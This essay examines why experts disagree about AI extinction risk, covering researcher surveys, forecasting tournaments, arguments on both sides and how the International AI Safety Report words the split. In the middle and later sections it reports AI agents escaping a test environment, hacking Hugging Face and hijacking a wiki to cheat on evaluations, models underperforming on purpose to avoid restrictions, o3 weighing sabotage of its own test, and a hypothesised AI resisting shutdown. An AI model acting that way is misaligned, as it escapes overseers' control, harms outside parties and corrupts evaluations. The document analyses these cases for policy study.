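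A University College London team surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). When asked what worried them most, only 3% named a threat to human existence. The team calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype" in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

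The 3% is weaker evidence for the low-risk view than it looks, because someone who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers were also spread over many subjects, and malicious use, one of the most common, reached only 11%. AI Impacts found something similar when it asked how concerning various scenarios for the next 30 years were. In the 2024 round, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. Together, the two surveys suggest that many AI researchers have real concerns about extinction, though few consider it their main concern.

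### Are the unworried experts less informed?

The AI Impacts surveys show how expert opinion varies but reveal little about why. Field (2025) tried to explain the variation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses, again a response rate of about 10%. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

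Field asked people how much they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for a probability of extinction, and found that their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

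These clusters are tendencies, and many respondents don't belong wholly to either. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. An assessment that sorted experts into concerned and skeptical groups would have no category for these respondents.

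Field also tested how well people knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which his results contradict.) The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. For example, Field asked about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those less familiar with it, 41% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

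Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, an assessment might have grounds to give the unworried experts less weight. But his evidence for this is thin:

- The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers.
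- Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom came through a single safety fellowship. People like that know the terms and are worried, so even a few of them could produce much of a correlation this weak.
- The cause may run in the opposite direction, because someone who finds AI catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to learn the vocabulary.

Field's survey included an experiment that bears on this last point. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, then asked for their views again. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. This doesn't refute Field's explanation, because less than five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a subject, and only 87 people got that far in the survey. But it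 gives some reason to doubt that simply telling skeptics the arguments would change their minds.

The most worried participants, for their part, knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Each side could therefore accuse the other of being uninformed.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament that compared specialists with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This question is narrower than the one AI Impacts used because it has a deadline and leaves out disempowerment.

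IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the tournament's figure near 3%, without identifying it as the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was roughly a tenth of that. Individuals differed far more than the groups did. Even after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

One argument for trusting the superforecasters is that they have been right about other things. Another is that, unlike superforecasters, specialists who join a tournament about existential risk probably chose to work on the subject because they found it alarming, which would push their estimates up.

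Superforecasters' recent record on AI is poor, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Someone can misjudge how quickly AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But if the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk rested partly on an expectation of slow progress, those estimates should now be somewhat higher. Nobody will be able to score the extinction forecasts in the same way, because nobody would survive to record an extinction.

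Other expert studies count events much smaller than extinction as catastrophes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The study used a Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others reasoned and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. These ratings don't measure how likely the experts thought extinction was, so citing them as support for the high-risk view would be an exaggeration.

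### Who counts as an expert?

The estimates vary greatly with the people asked:

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | About a tenth of the specialists' figure |
| Specialists in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
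| Leading figures in work on AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 (59 people) | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or disempowerment if AI develops unimpeded | Between 40% and 60% |

The last row comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and shows how strong self-selection can be. The organisers adapted their question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The change in wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are plainly not typical. The audience weren't experts, but experts who choose to work on AI safety are also self-selected.

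Statements by individual insiders are even less representative. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The newspaper's summary of the article attributes that estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the series, acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety team members are overrepresented.

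Counting such people may also overstate how many independent opinions they hold. AI safety is still a "small world", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which notes that two of the prominent researchers it quotes are married to each other. Ten colleagues who have discussed the same arguments for years provide less evidence than ten people who reached similar conclusions independently. The same applies to skeptics in a close-knit research group.

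Each group that might count as experts has a claim to expertise and an obvious weakness. Published AI researchers know how the systems work, but most have never studied catastrophic risk. Safety researchers have studied it, but many entered the field because they were already worried. AI company employees see systems before the public does, but their employers profit from AI. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her for that reason. Superforecasters have the best general forecasting record but less technical knowledge.

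People outside all these groups have some of the relevant knowledge. Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how far an engineered disease could spread, whether isolated communities could survive and how quickly governments would respond. AI Impacts and Field recruited mainly through machine-learning publications, so they probably reached few epidemiologists or emergency planners.

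## When has a minority view earned a place in an assessment?

Surveys can't settle which view most experts hold, so an assessment panel has to examine the reasons for each view as well as how many people hold it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, mostly with climate change in mind. They disagree about whether anyone can reliably tell useful dissent from harmful dissent.

### Tests for judging experts and dissent

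Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) considers a layperson who hears two experts contradict each other and can't judge the subject directly. He describes five kinds of evidence that this person could use:

- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each
- what people who can judge expertise say about them, for example through credentials
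- whether interests or biases might explain either opinion
- how often each has been right before

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these tests, because a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Extinction forecasts have no track record, and success at forecasting AI progress is only a rough substitute. A minister reading an assessment therefore has to rely on the weaker tests. The panel's members are better placed because they can follow the arguments themselves.

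In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that dissent, which normally helps science by exposing mistakes, harms it when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the disputed hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards, it shifts risk from producers to the public, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Scientists then waste time answering bad objections and may become reluctant to state their findings plainly.

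Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that no criteria of this kind can reliably identify harmful dissent. Scientists often disagree about what the standards are and how to weigh the risks, so a panel that tried to exclude harmful dissent could also exclude sound criticism.

AI extinction risk illustrates their objection. A chip company that dismisses the risk looks like a harmful dissenter if the disputed hypothesis is that advanced AI might kill everyone. But if the hypothesis is that development can safely continue, the dissenters are the people issuing warnings, and heeding them could deprive patients of new treatments if the warnings are wrong. Forecasting extinction has no settled standards that either side could break. The fourth condition also fits poorly, because extinction would kill the producers along with the public, even though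 the companies collect most of the profits in the meantime.

Mikkel Gerken's *How to Balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2020) is more directly useful to someone drafting a report. Gerken contrasts a norm of treating opposing hypotheses evenly with a norm of reporting the most reliably supported ones. These norms conflict whenever the hypotheses have unequal support. He proposes reporting opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each.

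A minority view can earn a place in an assessment without getting as much space as the majority view. A reasonable minimum is that people with relevant knowledge hold the view, that they give reasons others can examine, and that nobody has clearly refuted those reasons. The panel would then have to tell readers what kind of reasons support it.

### Why counting experts can mislead

Goldman warns that agreement adds little when people only repeat a leader's opinion. If a guru has a hundred followers who accept whatever the guru says, a layperson who hears all of them learns no more than one who hears the guru alone.

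Statisticians have a formula for less extreme cases. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, their estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have correlation *r*. Their average is then as informative as the average of this many independent estimates:

> n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of experts | Correlation between their errors | Equivalent number of independent experts |
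|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging more estimates tends to cancel out independent errors but not shared ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Adding 900 more makes almost no difference, so five people who reached their estimates separately would be more informative than all 1,000.

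Nobody has measured this correlation for AI experts, but it could be high in close-knit research groups on either side. Experts can also agree because they have all seen the same good evidence. In that case, the panel should report the evidence and not count each expert who has seen it as further confirmation.

A panel could also compare arguments instead of people. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions they found about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments from different speakers, 82% of the pairs had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships.

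The podcast guests rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what today's systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to infer. Still, the result suggests that a report could be much more informative than "experts disagree" if it named the forecasts and causal claims in dispute.

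### The argument for the high-risk view

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the main argument for the high-risk view before they turn to its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do, so it may end up pursuing something else. King Midas got the golden touch he had asked for, and then couldn't eat.
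2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its goal unchanged.
3. A system that can improve its own abilities could become far more capable than humans, possibly in a short time.
4. People notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, but it resists.
5. By then it can plan and persuade so much better than people that they can't regain control.

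The five-step argument ends with loss of control. Extinction requires a sixth step, in which the system either has both a reason and the means to kill everyone or changes the environment so much that nobody survives. Many people who accept the first five steps think the sixth is likely, because a system that took over the world's resources for its own purposes might leave too little for humans. But the evidence for the first five steps doesn't establish the sixth.

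A six-step argument is also very sensitive to how likely each step is. If each step has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 1.6%. At 80% per step it is about 26%, and at 90% about 53%. Two experts who disagree only moderately about each step could therefore end up on opposite sides of the debate. This calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, especially deliberate misuse. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery AI to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. These were only computer designs, and a chemical weapon would be a poor means of killing everyone. An engineered pathogen is more worrying because it can spread by itself.

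Some of the steps now have experimental support. The laboratory experiments that Bengio and colleagues reviewed show that current systems can deceive in pursuit of a goal, but the experimenters had told some of the models to achieve the goal "at all costs". Experiments with that instruction provide little evidence of how often models would deceive without it.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to explain this way. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the model attacked "on its own", and that within a few weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own systems. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it to cheat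 in tests.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Those agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. This fits the first two steps of the argument quite well, since the agents had an ordinary goal and pursued it through an intermediate aim that their developers had not authorised. The attack also shows that a leading company could fail to contain its own systems during a test.

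The incidents are good evidence that agents will exceed their authority, but weak evidence about the later steps, on which the probability of extinction mostly depends. They don't show that the agents wanted to stay switched on or to harm people. They took place in an evaluation of hacking skills, so attacking a computer system was close to what the agents were supposed to do. Breaking into a company's servers for information about a test is also very far from killing eight billion people.

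### The argument for the low-risk view

The most common objection is that nobody has described a convincing way for AI to kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that even a hostile superintelligence would need some way to kill every human. He says he has never seen people worried about extinction deal with this problem well. He thinks the best attempt is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he finds its account of the extinction itself weak.

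When asked exactly how AI would cause extinction, defenders of the high-risk view often reply that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. That is a fair answer to a request for exact details. However, intelligence can help a system find a way to kill everyone only if one exists. The rules of chess guarantee that checkmate is possible, but nobody knows whether there is a practical way to kill the people in every submarine, remote island and Antarctic station.

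Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, based in Montreal and at Google, develop the physical objections in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They were responding to the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which many AI scientists called extinction risk a global priority. They say that one species has driven another extinct in three ways: by competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands. AI systems depend on people for power plants, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive.

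They accept that the argument would weaken if machines could run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. They consider this distant, partly because robotics progresses much more slowly than software, and they expect several "checkpoints" along the way at which people could intervene. For example, governments would have to decide to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

Their case is strong against a sudden extinction caused by current systems, but has some weaknesses as a long-term forecast:

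- A list of past causes can't rule out a new one. Humans had never engineered a pathogen before the twentieth century either.
- One of their own examples undermines the reassurance. They point out that plants probably helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian by changing the atmosphere, which shows that a species can destroy others without hunting them or intending any harm.
- Dependence protects people only while it lasts, and a system that could plan ahead might wait.
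- Checkpoints work only if people notice them and are willing to stop. The wiki hijacking took place earlier in the year, but the public learned of it only in September.

In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a spam filter does. But the history he cites consists of cases where people survived the first failure and could learn from it, and Yampolskiy doubts that we would get that chance with superintelligent AI. Yampolskiy's argument has a gap too. He concludes that nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of a superintelligent system, but that doesn't imply a high probability of disaster, since nobody can guarantee the permanent safety of an aircraft either.

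Another objection is that nothing could refute the high-risk view, because its holders can treat bad behavior by a model as confirmation of the danger and good behavior as a sign that the model may be hiding its intentions. Anyone who argues like this has stopped making a testable claim. But several steps in the high-risk argument can be tested individually. Researchers can measure whether models resist being switched off without being prompted to, and whether methods that detect deception in models built to be deceptive also find it in ordinary ones. Repeated negative results from good tests should lower a worried expert's estimate of the risk. The low-risk view has the same problem in a worse form when its holders call extinction impossible, since only extinction could prove them wrong.

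Swoboda and colleagues observe that academics worried about AI extinction risk have published detailed books and papers, while most of the criticism appears in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces. An assessment of published research may therefore find far more material on the worried side, even if many experts on the other side simply haven't thought the subject worth a paper. In that case, a panel that measured support by counting citations would give too much weight to the high-risk view. But critics may equally have published little because their arguments fail when worked out in detail. The only way to find out is to develop those arguments, as Swoboda and colleagues try to do for three popular objections.

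Goldman's test of interests doesn't favour either side here. One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google.

### Two extreme claims

In September 2026, two public statements brought the dispute to a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was a 0% chance that the world would end by 2030.

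Marcus sensibly treats Coxon's sentence as a claim about what other people believe. Someone who spent three years inside the two companies can report what his colleagues say in private. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed and repeated his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. This is decent evidence that the belief is sincere and fairly common among staff, but much weaker evidence that it is true, because these colleagues heard the same arguments in the same offices, and their technical skill gives them no special knowledge of pandemics or war.

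The word "could" also makes the claim weaker than it sounds, because it covers a chance of one in ten thousand as well as one in two. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030* quotes Coxon telling CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", since current models can't outsmart people well enough to cause it. His warning therefore depends on a forecast that AI will soon begin to improve itself faster than people can supervise it. An assessment could cite him as a witness to opinion inside the companies, but it would need other evidence for the forecast.

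Huang made his claim in an interview with CBS. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) reports that he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026) quotes him as saying "0% chance", referring to 2030. He had been less careful in July, when he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", without giving a time limit (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026).

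Taken literally, 0% can't be right, because under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Someone who held it would have to ignore a clear demonstration that an AI system was about to release a lethal virus. Huang may simply have meant that the chance is too small to matter, which is a respectable opinion about the next four years. Richards and colleagues, who make a far more detailed case for the low-risk view, still say that extinction by superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility".

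Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world by 2030* presents Huang as replying to Hubinger, but Hubinger's estimate runs until 2036 rather than 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over the decade would amount to about 4% by the end of 2030. Someone who expected dangerous systems only in the 2030s could accept Hubinger's 10% and agree with Huang that the chance before then is close to zero. A report that compared the two numbers without their dates would exaggerate the disagreement.

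Huang also suggested that people who issue such warnings have "ulterior reasons". The same suspicion applies to him, because his company, Nvidia, is the leading supplier of AI chips and he argues against new regulation. Marcus accuses people who worry about extinction of helping AI companies by making their products sound powerful enough to attract investors. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom, and think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and the worry followed. Interests give readers a reason to check a claim more carefully, but Huang's view could be profitable for him and still be correct.

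### Does disagreement show that the field is immature?

Some people who are worried about AI use the lack of consensus as an argument for their side. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts AI with nuclear physics. It supposes that practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have accepted that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe. But the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI are split, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio worried and LeCun dismissive. The page argues that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about what their own machines will do.

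A field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, couldn't build a nuclear bomb. According to the page, AI is different because companies "grow" powerful systems through training without understanding how they work. The page therefore treats disagreement as a warning sign, though not as proof of the book's thesis.

The argument that the field is immature is persuasive. A view is fringe when researchers in a mature field have tested and rejected it, as they did with the claim that vaccines cause autism. Nobody has done a comparable test for AI extinction, and neither side is a tiny minority in the surveys, so a panel would be wrong to describe either as fringe.

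The comparison with the Manhattan Project is less convincing. People would wage thermonuclear war deliberately, with weapons whose effects they can calculate. A closer parallel is the worry among some of the project's physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists disagreed for a time, then used established physics to calculate that it would not happen. AI researchers have no theory that could settle their dispute this way. This supports the claim that the field is immature, but it gives no reason to think that the worried side is right. In an immature field, a confident prediction of doom is as poorly supported as a confident dismissal. Three prizewinners who worked closely together for years are also a very small sample of expert opinion, even before correcting for the correlation between their views.

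### Can anyone estimate the probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. They consider three ways of obtaining a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened, but there are no similar events to count for AI extinction. An engineer or astronomer can calculate a probability from a tested theory, but there is no such theory of how AI would develop and affect society. The third way is subjective judgment, which they think deserves little trust here, however precise the resulting figure looks.

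Subjective judgments of rare events are hard to check even when many such events can be observed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and the true chance is 3%. About one time in five, no more than one of the events will happen, and the forecaster will appear to have been right. There are no past human extinctions to check forecasts against, yet the difference between two forecasts could decide a policy. Specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament differed by about a factor of ten, so whether a government that acted on any risk above 1% would act could depend on which group it believed.

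The argument applies to low numbers as much as high ones. A minister who rejects 10% as guesswork can't rely on 0.1%, and one who decides to do nothing is also assuming that the risk is small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments can choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This works well for inexpensive measures, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to take an expensive one, such as halting the training of more capable models, which is justified at some probabilities and not at others.

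Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to single numbers for a different reason. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that he largely agrees with Coxon but refuses to give one probability, because a single number makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice" when it depends on what companies and governments do. He thinks the chance is very low if they choose well and much higher if they don't. An expert who believes this could still give two estimates, one for each case. Both would be guesses, but a government would find the gap between them more useful than their average.

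If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a panel can still report that the estimates exist and how widely they vary, but it should not present the median estimate as a measurement of the risk.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

With most products, regulators can correct a mistake after some people have been hurt. Nobody could correct a mistake about extinction, so people who worry about the risk argue that developers should have to demonstrate safety before they continue. Their opponents answer that anyone who wants to restrict a useful technology should first show that the danger is real.

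One way to compare the two positions is by expected value. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one percentage point is worth taking if it costs less than 1% of what extinction would destroy. Because the loss would be enormous, even a small reduction can justify a large cost. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If the loss from extinction counts as infinite, any probability above zero justifies any finite cost of prevention, and the same would be true of any invented catastrophe whose loss was counted as infinite.

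Their objection defeats the version of the argument that assumes an infinite loss. It is much weaker against someone who treats the loss as finite and puts its probability at 5%, because people routinely insure against less likely events. The argument then depends on whether the 5% estimate is credible.

Richards and colleagues also point out that the world spends little on preventing asteroid strikes, because a large one is improbable. But astronomers have searched for near-Earth asteroids and found more than 90% of those over a kilometre wide, none of which is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Low spending on deflection is reasonable partly because this search met the burden of proof. No comparable search for dangerous behaviour in AI systems has been completed, and nobody yet knows how to conduct one that would be as conclusive.

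How much proof it is reasonable to require also depends on the proposed action. More research and monitoring would cost little, and Richards and colleagues themselves support some research into existential risk. A temporary ban on improving AI, which Coxon has suggested, would mean giving up a great deal, and a government could reasonably ask for stronger evidence first. Governments could lift the ban later, but some of its effects would be permanent, since lifting it would not help patients who had died waiting for a treatment that AI might have discovered.

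An assessment panel can include an argument that falls well short of justifying a government ban, because reporting a view doesn't restrict anyone. The panel still has to describe the evidence accurately and avoid implying that it endorses the argument.

It also matters when developers have to prove that a model is safe, because a model can be dangerous before its release. Huang told CBS that companies should go "as fast as we can" but never ship unsafe products, which places the burden of proof on developers at release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and at least one of the models involved had not yet been released.

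## Have AI assessments given the two views false balance?

Nobody seems to have published a study that tests AI assessments for false balance, as Boykoff and Boykoff did for newspapers. A close reading can partly fill the gap, although there is no second coder to catch mistakes, and another reader might judge some phrases differently. The main text to examine is the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, in which Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on loss of control. The interim version of May 2024 and the first full edition of January 2025 show how the wording has changed.

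Four questions help to tell a fair description of a split from a misleading one:

- How many experts hold each view?
- Who are they?
- What evidence does each view have?
- Do the experts disagree about how likely the outcome is, how soon it could happen or how bad it would be?

### How the wording changed

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) divided experts on loss of control into three groups, as did the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. The February 2026 edition divided them into only two.

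| Edition | How the writers grouped the experts | Time frame |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible; likely; "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration" | None |
| January 2025 | Implausible; "likely to occur"; "a modest-likelihood risk" | "Within the next several years" |
| February 2026 | Implausible; "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" | None |

The middle group's estimate went from "low" to "modest" in eight months. Taken literally, this is a large change, because the first version has no time limit, the second covers only the next several years, and the risk over a few years can't exceed the risk over all time. Expert opinion may have moved sharply, or only the wording may have changed. Readers can't tell which, because neither word has a number attached.

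The 2026 wording seems to merge the middle group with the experts who thought loss of control likely. "Sufficiently likely that they merit attention" covers both someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 60%. The phrase is vague, but it improves on the invented sentence about experts who "expect" extinction because it includes people who think the outcome is improbable but still worth worrying about.

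The improvement doesn't extend to the discussion of extinction. In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts believe outcomes as extreme as human extinction "are plausible". Others think them implausible and argue that AI systems "will never develop the necessary capabilities" or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Calling extinction plausible is a much weaker claim than saying AI will "never" have the necessary capabilities, which is about as strong as a forecast can be. An expert who expects the capabilities to arrive in 50 years, and has no strong opinion about what happens then, fits neither description.

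Many officials will read only the executive summary. The January 2025 summary included the three-way split, but the 2026 summary doesn't mention any disagreement about loss of control. It defines the term and states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk but are improving in relevant areas. It does record that economists disagree about jobs. Neither the 2026 summary nor the UN panel's summary uses the word "extinction". Because the 2026 summary presents neither view, false balance can't mislead a minister who reads nothing else, and that minister is more likely to conclude wrongly that experts agree.

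### How many experts, and which ones?

None of the passages on loss of control in the 2026 edition gives a number of experts or a percentage. Bengio and colleagues had figures available, since they cite Field's survey and the 2023 AI Impacts survey to support the statement that experts disagree, but they print no results from either.

Such figures would show the 2026 sentence to be unfair only under some definitions of "plausible". By the newest AI Impacts results, which came out after the 2026 edition, the sentence gives the low-risk view too much weight if a 1% chance counts as plausible, is about right if the threshold is 10%, and favours the high-risk view if it is 25%. A critic would therefore have to define "plausible", which the writers never did, to show that the sentence is falsely balanced.

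Readers have to look up the citations to find out who holds each view. The six citations for the view that extinction is plausible include a *Science* article by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and many others, and a paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. The "some" who find extinction plausible therefore include the Safety Report's chair, Bengio, and four of its senior advisers, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Russell, but readers cannot learn this from the text alone. It is reasonable to cite them, since they are among the most prominent researchers in the field, but knowing their roles would help readers judge whether "some experts" means a fringe.

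The four citations for the opposite view are an odd selection. One is an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* and another is a discourse analysis of AI hype. The other two are studies of other people's skepticism. Roman Yampolskiy, who is himself worried about the risk, co-wrote one of these. The other is the paper by Swoboda and colleagues, including Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the Safety Report. Well-known skeptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus did not write or co-write any of the four.

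The likely reason, which Swoboda and colleagues identified, is that skeptics rarely make their case in academic papers. The effect is still unfortunate, because a reader who follows up both sets of citations will find leading computer scientists arguing for one view and mainly commentary for the other. The sources differ so much in kind that the nearly even count of six citations to four means little.

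The earlier editions identified the worried experts more openly than the 2026 edition. The 2024 edition noted that several hundred AI researchers had signed the May 2023 statement calling extinction risk a global priority, but added that the statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* instead said that loss of control was "among the concerns" that led people to sign, and that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The claim about motives is probably true of many signatories, but the statement doesn't say why they signed. With this change, evidence that the 2024 edition had treated cautiously became fairly strong support for the high-risk view. The loss-of-control section of the 2026 edition doesn't mention the statement.

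Some of the 2024 wording may have the opposite problem, making a common opinion sound unusual. The interim report attributes the opinion that loss of control "deserves consideration" to "a subset of researchers". A subset can be any size, but most readers will picture a minority. The opinion is modest and may well be the majority view, since most respondents to Field's small survey thought that technical researchers should be concerned about the broader category of catastrophic risks.

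### What evidence does each view have?

The 2026 edition covers evidence much better than it covers opinion. Bengio and colleagues sort the research by the three conditions that would together produce a loss of control, and report results on several sides of the question. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that the task might be a test and considered whether to sabotage its own performance.

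Other experiments show how a system can end up with a goal nobody intended. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another study, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

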